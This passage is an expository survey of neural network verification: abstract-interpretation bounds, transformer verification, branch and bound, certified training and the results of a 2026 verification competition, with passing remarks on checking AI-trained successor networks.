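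Reluplex is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because a ReLU network always finishes. Each unit is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving 0. Once a verifier fixes which units are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can check it. The difficulty is the number of cases, since the aircraft networks have 300 units each and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive units.

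Reluplex avoids most of these cases by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each unit one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after. The algorithm lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues also proved the problem NP-complete, so any complete method will probably be too slow on some networks.

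AI2 is incomplete, which lets it handle larger networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. It was the first scalable analyser to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks, and it used domains that already existed for ordinary programs. The general soundness proof for abstract interpretation also applies to networks, so if the over-approximation of the outputs lies inside Y, the property holds.

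### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation gives every unit a lower bound l and an upper bound u. To carry the bounds through a layer, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries replaced by 0. Then

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

When a weight is negative, the input's lower bound gives the output's upper bound, and the input's upper bound gives the output's lower bound. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The analysis needs little more computation than running the network a few times.

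Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of what intervals lose. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Intervals put y₁ and y₂ in [−2, 2], which is correct, and therefore put z in [−4, 4]. But z = 2x₁, so it really lies in [−2, 2]. For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to be 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

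The error grows with depth. Two applications of the layer that produced y₁ and y₂ double both inputs, so ten multiply them by 32. Intervals double in width at each application, so after ten they give [−1024, 1024] instead of the true range, [−32, 32].

A zonotope keeps track of where uncertainty comes from. It writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so

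y₁ = ε₁ + ε₂, y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂ and z = 2ε₁.

The ε₂ terms cancel, so z lies in [−2, 2], which is its exact range. The bounds are also exact for any layer without a ReLU, because adding and scaling such expressions loses no precision.

Gehr and colleagues give an example in which the choice of domain determines whether a property can be proved. They start from the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, a suitable zonotope contains seven, and a polyhedron contains five. A layer then computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the specification requires the result to be at least −2. All four points satisfy it. The zonotope and the polyhedron are precise enough to prove this, but the box is not, because it allows a result of −3.

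### The triangle around a ReLU

A ReLU is easy to bound when its input can't change sign. If u ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0 the output equals the input. The unit is unstable if l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU then has a bend, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y and a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where y is the input and a the output. The upper edge joins the two ends of the graph.

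Suppose the network applies a ReLU to y₁ from the example, so a₁ = ReLU(y₁). Since y₁ lies in [−2, 2], the upper edge of the triangle gives the bound a₁ ≤ 0.5y₁ + 1. When y₁ is 0, the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1.

Intervals keep only the range of a₁, which is [0, 2], and forget its connection with y₁. A zonotope can't represent the triangle, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. It can use a parallelogram with a new noise symbol:

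a₁ = 0.5y₁ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃.

This preserves the connection with y₁ but gives a₁ the range [−1, 2], which includes negative values that no ReLU can output. AI2 handled the bend by cutting a zonotope in two at zero, treating each part separately and joining the results. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepZ, which instead uses approximations designed for ReLUs and for the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid.

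A third domain keeps one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each unit. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) used it in CROWN, described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh and colleagues used a very similar one in DeepPoly. The upper bound is the upper edge of the triangle, and the lower bound is a ≥ αy for some slope α between 0 and 1. Every such slope is sound because αy never exceeds the unit's output, which is 0 when y is negative and y otherwise.

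Keeping both of the triangle's lower edges, α = 0 and α = 1, would be more precise, but each sum over units would then have a separate bound for every combination of edges. A sum of 20 unstable units with positive weights would have 2²⁰ lower bounds, about a million, after a single layer.

CROWN also covers smooth functions such as tanh, whose graph is S-shaped. Where the curve bends downwards, the chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it, so CROWN uses these lines as the lower and upper bounds. Where the curve bends upwards, the chord gives the upper bound and a tangent gives the lower bound.

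### Backward substitution

Linear bounds are useful because a verifier can trace them back to the input. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of units, the verifier replaces each unit with its linear upper bound if its weight is positive, or its linear lower bound if its weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of units in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain.

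For z, which involves no ReLU, the substitution gives z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and so the exact range [−2, 2]. Now let a₂ = ReLU(y₂), and consider the sum a₁ + a₂. Its upper bound is

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (0.5y₁ + 1) + (0.5y₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

With α = 0 for both units, the lower bound is 0. The true range is [0, 2], so the analysis loses some precision at the ReLUs, but less than interval analysis would, which gives [0, 4].

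| | z = y₁ + y₂ | a₁ = ReLU(y₁) | a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Intervals | [−4, 4] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |

The last step computes the largest value of a linear function of the inputs, Λx + c, over the input set X. If X is the set of inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, this value is Λx₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Λ.

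Singh and colleagues work this example through to a full robustness proof. The network continues with b₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), and its two scores are b₁ + b₂ + 1 and b₂. DeepPoly bounds the first score by [1, 5.5] and the second by [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. But when DeepPoly substitutes into the difference of the scores, b₂ cancels and leaves b₁ + 1, which lies in [1, 4]. The first score is therefore higher for every input in X, so the network gives them all the same label.

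The best slope for the lower bound depends on the property to be proved. For a₁ + a₂, a slope of 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0, while a slope of 1 gives 2x₁, whose minimum is −2. For a₁ − y₁, a slope of 1 gives the exact lower bound of 0, and a slope of 0 gives −2. DeepPoly chooses 0 or 1 for each unit, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. A later method, α-CROWN, treats each slope as an adjustable number and improves them all by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights.

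Backward substitution takes far more computation than interval propagation. In a network with L layers of at most n units, bounding one unit takes time proportional to n²L, and the verifier must bound every unit that might be unstable before it can construct that unit's triangle. Much of this work is matrix multiplication, which suits the chips that run neural networks.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which works out in advance which units each bound can refer to and generates an analyser specialised to one architecture. The analyser works for any weights, so a system that retrains its successors without changing their architecture could generate it once and run it on every update.

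Scepter's correctness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to account for rounding, and they point out that Reluplex does not, so it can miss real violations.

### What attention adds

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a step called attention that ReLU networks lack. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. From each vector, attention computes a query, a key and a value, using fixed weights. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. A function called softmax turns a position's scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

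weight j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The output at that position is the average of all the values, using these weights.

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities. It has to do this again when the softmax weights multiply the values.

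Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for these networks. They bound a product qk between two planes. Suppose q lies in [l_q, u_q] and k in [l_k, u_k]. Since q − l_q and k − l_k are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k.

The product (q − l_q)(u_k − k) is never negative either, which gives

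qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

Both bounds are linear in q and k, so the verifier can combine them with the bounds from other layers.

Shi and colleagues split softmax into simpler steps. They bound each exponential between two lines, add up the bounds for the denominator, bound its reciprocal in the same way, and treat the division as another product. This split loses the fact that each numerator also appears in its own denominator. With two scores, each between 0 and 1, the true weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier using plain intervals for each step would put the numerator between 1 and 2.72 and the denominator between 2 and 5.44, and so allow a weight of 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds for softmax as a whole, which certified significantly more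 cases than earlier linear bounds.

Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so backward substitution is slow on long texts. Shi and colleagues therefore carry linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and substitute backwards through the rest. In a test on small models trained on Yelp reviews, they measured how far one word's vector could move before the verifier could no longer prove that the prediction stayed the same. Substituting backwards everywhere certified an average distance of 0.947 in 140 seconds. Their combination certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, while going forwards everywhere took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

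Intervals were almost useless on a three-layer transformer, where they certified that the model's answer would not change within an average distance of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.072 for linear bounds. The nearest replacement word that changed the answer was at an average distance of 1.09, so even the linear bounds may be far below the true safe distance.

Shi and colleagues also made the networks easier to bound by removing the division by a measure of spread that transformers normally use to rescale their vectors. This tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same.

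### Combining two bounds on a product

The planes that Shi and colleagues use are not the only ones. Their lower plane touches the product's surface where q or k is at its minimum and lies furthest below it where both are at their maximum. Starting from (u_q − q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 instead gives a plane with the opposite strengths:

qk ≥ u_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·u_k.

Taking the larger of the earlier plane (L₁) and this one (L₂) at each point gives a better lower bound than either plane alone, but the result has a crease where they meet, so it is not linear. Keeping both planes for every product would multiply the number of bounds, as keeping both lower edges of the triangle would.

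Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, introduce a method called BuFFeT that handles the crease as if it were a unit in a ReLU network. The larger of L₁ and L₂ equals

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

BuFFeT replaces this ReLU with its linear lower bound α(L₂ − L₁), which gives the plane (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. This plane is sound for every α from 0 to 1, because a weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. Setting α to 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. BuFFeT treats the upper planes the same way.

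A blend of the two planes can give a tighter lower bound than either plane alone. Suppose a query q and a key k both equal some number t between 0 and 2, which is possible because both come from the same input, and the verifier needs a lower bound on qk − t. The true minimum of t² − t is −0.25. L₁ is 0 here, so subtracting t gives −t, which has a minimum of −2. L₂ is 4t − 4, so subtracting t gives 3t − 4, which has a minimum of −4. With α = ¼, the blended plane is ¾L₁ + ¼L₂ = t − 1, and subtracting t gives a lower bound of −1.

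BuFFeT has two ways of choosing α. The faster version uses DeepPoly's area rule, which picks 0 or 1 according to whether L₂ − L₁ can fall further below zero or rise further above it. If the verifier has only the separate ranges of q and k, these two distances always equal (u_q − l_q)(u_k − l_k), so the rule cannot choose between the planes without information about how q and k vary together.

The slower version gives every product its own α and adjusts them all by gradient descent to increase the margin, a guaranteed lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds the others. Each round recomputes the bounds for the whole network, and the search stops as soon as the margin is positive. Liu and colleagues found that this version usually certified larger regions but took far longer.

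The tuned slopes can serve as a certificate. The checker only has to confirm that each slope lies between 0 and 1 and compute the bounds once, however long a parent spends finding the slopes.

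## Why bounds on neural networks are loose and how they are tightened

A sound verifier often fails to verify a safe network because its bounds are too wide, and bounds tend to widen with depth. In the earlier example, ten layers of sums and differences made the intervals 32 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that interval widths grow by roughly ρᵏ over k such layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. In the example ρ is 2, but each layer stretches its inputs by only √2 on average. The difference arises because the minus signs let terms cancel, which interval bounds don't take into account.

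To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried replacing linear bounds with intervals in parts of some networks. This moved the final bounds by about 2.5 to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by up to 792 in a six-layer network. Linear bounds also lose precision at unstable ReLUs, and choosing different slopes cannot always recover it.

### The convex barrier

Linear bounds replace the bent graph of a ReLU with a convex region, which is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. This replacement is called a relaxation. A single-neuron relaxation bounds each unit separately, and the tightest is the triangle.

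Even the triangle can't give exact bounds for every network. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units, for x between −1 and 1, always outputs 0. But when x is 0, the triangle allows each unit any value from 0 to 0.5, so the bounds on the difference are −0.5 and 0.5. A multi-neuron relaxation, which bounds several units jointly, can include the constraint that the two units are equal and get exactly 0.

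Another example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 because it ignores how the ReLU's output depends on x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, that output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding this inequality to the relaxation gives the correct bound of 1.

It might seem that a relaxation covering enough units would always be exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it would not, even if it treated every layer as precisely as a convex region can. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

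u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs.

The true minimum of the output is 1. The output would be 0 if u₁ and u₂ were both 1, but they never are. When both are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When either is 0, its term alone contributes 1.

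The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (2, 0) and (0, 2) as values of (u₁, u₂). A convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces that point, but the relaxation of the later layers can't exclude it because it doesn't use the inputs. The lower bound is therefore at most 0. If the specification requires an output of at least 0.5, the result is a false alarm.

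Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't help, because one can insert layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged until the two halves of the network are too far apart to be treated together. Mao and colleagues show that the error remains when the relaxation covers any fixed number of layers, or even any fixed fraction of the network short of the whole. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but doing so would amount to solving the original problem. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend it to smooth functions such as tanh. They checked their proofs in Lean.

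### Adding units or splitting the inputs

Mao and colleagues prove that two methods give exact bounds despite the barrier. One is to add units that don't change what the network computes. In their example, the output f is never below 1, so the network can instead return 1 + ReLU(f − 1), which equals f. Since a ReLU is never negative, even interval analysis then gives a lower bound of 1. A similar addition makes the upper bound exact.

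Adding the units requires already knowing the exact minimum, so the method isn't practical. But it shows that looseness depends on how a network is written, as with the two programs that computed x = 6 in different ways. A builder who doesn't know the exact range can still clip the output to the permitted range, as in the tank controller, but only if the specification limits the outputs themselves and not, say, how they vary between similar inputs.

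The other way is to split the inputs into pieces and bound each piece separately. In the example, it is enough to split according to whether each of the two first-layer units is active:

- If both are active, the output is at least (1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂) = 3 + 2x₁, which is at least 1.
- If only one is active, the other contributes exactly 1, and the active one contributes at least 0.
- If neither is active, the output is 2.

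The smallest of these bounds, 1, is exact, and each case needs only linear bounds on single units. Mao and colleagues show that splitting always eventually gives exact bounds. They also show that the best layerwise relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes much more computation with the layerwise relaxation, and existing verifiers mostly use single-neuron bounds with more splitting.

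### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into smaller cases until it can bound each one tightly enough. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. To show that a quantity such as the correct label's margin is always positive, the verifier proceeds as follows:

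1. Compute a lower bound from linear bounds on the units, adjusting the slopes α to raise it.
2. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and make two new cases, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive. The unit is linear in each, so it no longer needs a triangle.
4. Repeat for each new case.

Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, the network is linear in each case. If some case still has a negative minimum, the verifier can construct an input that violates the specification. The method is therefore complete, given enough time.

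Each split also adds a constraint on the inputs, which ordinary bound propagation can't use. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and we want a lower bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the case where the unit with input x₁ + x₂ is active, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring the constraint gives −3, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, but this case excludes that point because x₁ + x₂ is negative there.

Linear programming solvers can take the constraint into account, but they are slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the quantity, for some β ≥ 0. Within the case, this can only lower the quantity, so the minimum of the result over the whole square is a sound lower bound. With β = 1, this leaves x₁, and the bound rises from −3 to −1, which is exact. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can look for good values by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes. Wang and colleagues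 report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programming.

Choosing well which unit to split can save a lot of computation. Common rules estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and some then test the most promising candidates with a quick bound computation. A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes, for example by halving the range of one input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this approach, in which the linear bounds tighten as the boxes shrink and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once.

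Cutting planes carry information from one case to another. They are extra linear constraints that remove impossible or already settled combinations from the relaxation. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give an example in which the verifier finishes the case where units 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active. Let z₁ and z₃ be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The new constraint is

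z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

The constraint rules out fractional values such as z₁ = z₃ = 0.4, which the relaxation might otherwise use. It helps even when the verifier hasn't split either unit. Zhou and colleagues strengthen it by checking whether the proof still works without one of the splits. If the split on unit 3 is enough by itself, the constraint becomes z₃ ≥ 1.

An earlier method, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), took its constraints from a general-purpose optimisation solver. On large networks, such a solver may run out of time before it finds any constraints.

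### How this compares with CEGAR

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as splitting a problem whenever a false alarm arises, which is also the basic idea of CEGAR.

| Step | CEGAR on a program | Branch and bound on a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blocks of states based on the program's tests | One case containing all the inputs |
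| Check | Look for a run through the blocks to a forbidden state | Compute a lower bound for each case |
| If the check fails | Follow the suspect run with real states | Treat the case as undecided |
| Refine | Split the block where the false run broke down | Split the unit, or the input range, expected to improve the bound most |
| Reuse | New predicates can apply throughout the program | Cutting planes apply to every remaining case |
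| End | May never end if there are infinitely many states | Ends after at most 2ⁿ cases if it splits n unstable units |

CEGAR uses a particular false run to choose where to split. Branch and bound usually has only a negative bound, so it relies on estimates of which split will help. If it splits units, it always terminates, because a network has finitely many of them.

A finished search can also serve as a certificate that lists the cases and the values of α and β for each. The checker must then also confirm that the cases cover all the inputs, and the list may be very long.

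### The worst case

Every split can double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers depend heavily on heuristics to keep the search tree small. Since the verification problem is NP-complete, no heuristic is likely to do this for every network. Restricting the problem to simpler networks does little to help. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it remains NP-hard even for very simple networks, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a matching hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

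The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on its number of inputs. A hidden layer of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but with only five inputs, at most about 20 billion of them can occur. With 300 or more inputs, they may all occur. Enumerating the possible patterns is therefore feasible when there are few inputs, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method as the number of inputs grows. This makes controllers that read a few sensors easier to verify than networks that read images, since even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

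Hard problems sometimes become easy after small random changes, which helps explain why the simplex method is usually fast. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that exact verification of ReLU networks remains hard when their weights contain random noise. But a system that trains its own successor can aim for weights that are easier to verify than those ordinary training produces.

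### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training makes a network easier to bound by including the bounds in the training objective. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Training for robustness would ideally reduce the worst loss within distance ε of each example, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification.

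Adversarial training searches for a bad input near each example and trains on it. The search may miss the worst input, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss. The interval version propagates intervals through the network at each training step, then computes the loss from the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bound on every other label's score. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

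Networks trained only on adversarial inputs resist known attacks well but are very hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network labelled 88.67 per cent of test images correctly, and 72.41 per cent under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each.

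Tighter relaxations often train worse networks than looser ones do. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares several relaxations used to train the same network on handwritten digits. The network trained with intervals was proved robust on 86.8 per cent of test images, compared with 70.2 per cent for the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly and 69.8 per cent for DeepZ.

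Jovanović and colleagues attribute much of the difference between training with intervals and training with tighter relaxations to how the loss responds to changes in the weights. DeepPoly's area rule sets each lower slope to 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the loss jump. The gradient, which training uses to decide how to change the weights, does not reflect this jump. Other tight relaxations avoid jumps, but their losses depend on the weights in a more complicated way. The interval loss is continuous and less sensitive to changes in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that, with a perfect training method, a strictly tighter relaxation would never certify less, so the difficulty is in finding good weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation, because smoothing the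 loss let tight relaxations outperform the best existing methods in many settings on the same network architecture.

### What intervals can do in principle

In principle, interval bounds are nearly sufficient to certify a useful network. In 2020, Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved an interval universal approximation theorem, which Mao and colleagues summarise. For every continuous piecewise linear function and every margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that margin, and interval bounds on the network's output are correct to within the same margin. Later work extended the theorem to other activation functions.

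The theorem doesn't show how to train such a network, and exact results are harder to get than approximate ones. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, for some piecewise linear functions, every finite ReLU network that computes the function exactly has inexact interval bounds on some inputs. They also cite a result that interval bounds are good only if the signs of the weights are strongly restricted.

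If no weight in a network is negative, raising an input never lowers an output. Both bounds are then exact, because the network reaches the lower bound when every input is at its minimum and the upper bound when every input is at its maximum. But such a network can compute only functions that never decrease, so it can't subtract one input from another. Training for narrow intervals pushes a network some way towards this structure, which may help explain why it becomes less accurate.

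### The cost in accuracy

Current methods reduce this cost by mixing the two kinds of training. A typical loss is

(1 − λ) × adversarial loss + λ × interval loss,

for some λ between 0 and 1. This is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss, but training doesn't have to be sound, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. When Melis and colleagues lowered λ, ordinary accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust, rose at first and then collapsed.

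Melis and colleagues also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar method with the teacher's internal features. It includes results for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives De Palma's results for ImageNet and those of Melis and colleagues for the other sets. Brightness in the digit images runs from 0 to 1.

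| Images | Largest change allowed | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Certified network's ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 40.30% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

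The loss of ordinary accuracy is small for digits, but almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the larger change. Progress there has also been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training certifies 35.28 per cent, only about half a point less than their new method, although the plain method's ordinary accuracy is 5 points lower. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) systematically tuned several methods and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger changes, and that no method was best everywhere.

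A different architecture can help more than a better training loss. SortNet is designed so that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input. For the larger input change on CIFAR-10, it has a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 54.84 per cent, both better than the ReLU network in the table, but it does much worse for the smaller change. A parent that wants a verifiable successor may therefore have to choose the successor's architecture to suit the specification.

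A network with 65 per cent certified accuracy has proofs for about two thirds of the test images. A checker that relies on the network's outputs for safety needs a proof for every input the envelope allows, so these percentages don't measure how many successors it would accept.

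## The size of networks verified so far

Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each proof covers only limited changes to a single photograph. They have also proved that networks with a few thousand parameters keep simple simulated systems within safe limits, which is closer to what verifying a successor AI requires. The transformers verified so far are much smaller than a deployed language model, often by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

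### The 2026 competition

The best overall measure of progress is VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Benchmarks carry equal weight, and the best tool on each one gets 100 points.

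| Tool (place) | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Tasks solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

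SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases as branch and bound does. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found, but only slightly more than a quarter of the proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds.

Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So AI can already write most of a verifier that nearly matches the best one in the field. But a clean record in one competition doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, so a system that writes its own would still need that verifier to produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include requiring certificates from every tool.

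Without safeNLP, an easy benchmark that supplies almost a third of the tasks, the share settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN, falls from 94 to 91 per cent. The safeNLP networks have about 4,000 parameters and classify messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each message into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers rephrased each message in many ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier must determine whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The top two tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding violations in 662.

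A small verified classifier could screen what reaches a much larger system. But the safeNLP proofs don't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, so a new rephrasing may land outside the box. A violation may also be a point in the box that no real message produces.

Networks trained to be verifiable can still be hard to verify. One benchmark uses six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 tasks, which were weighted towards the slow cases. In one pair of these networks, which classify small photographs, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of unfinished tasks from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent and lowered certified accuracy from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent.

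The cersyve benchmark is the most like the envelope of a successor. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a certificate that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that, throughout a bounded region, the marked states obey the safety limits and form a post-fixpoint. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, proving six certificates correct and refuting the other six. The systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

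### The largest networks

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel of a photograph to changing every pixel slightly. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and the next three tools proved 15 or 16.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the top two tools solved 20 of its 21 tasks.

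Scepter, the program that generates a specialised analyser for one architecture, ran bound propagation on the networks with the most units in its developers' tests. Singh and colleagues used it to run DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million units, and on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The largest network that the other DeepPoly implementations they tested could handle had about 968,000 units.

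An analysis can finish and still produce bounds too loose to prove anything. Scepter is faster than earlier implementations, but in exact arithmetic it computes the same bounds, so running DeepPoly in Scepter won't by itself prove a property that DeepPoly is too imprecise to prove.

Extra speed does help when the verifier splits the inputs. One competition benchmark has 80 tasks about the stability of a neural controller for a small drone. With the same splitting procedure, Scepter solved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while the library underlying α,β-CROWN solved 12 within 25 seconds. Scepter bounded a median of 6.27 million small boxes per second. But the drone's state has only six variables, and splitting every input isn't practical for images, which have thousands.

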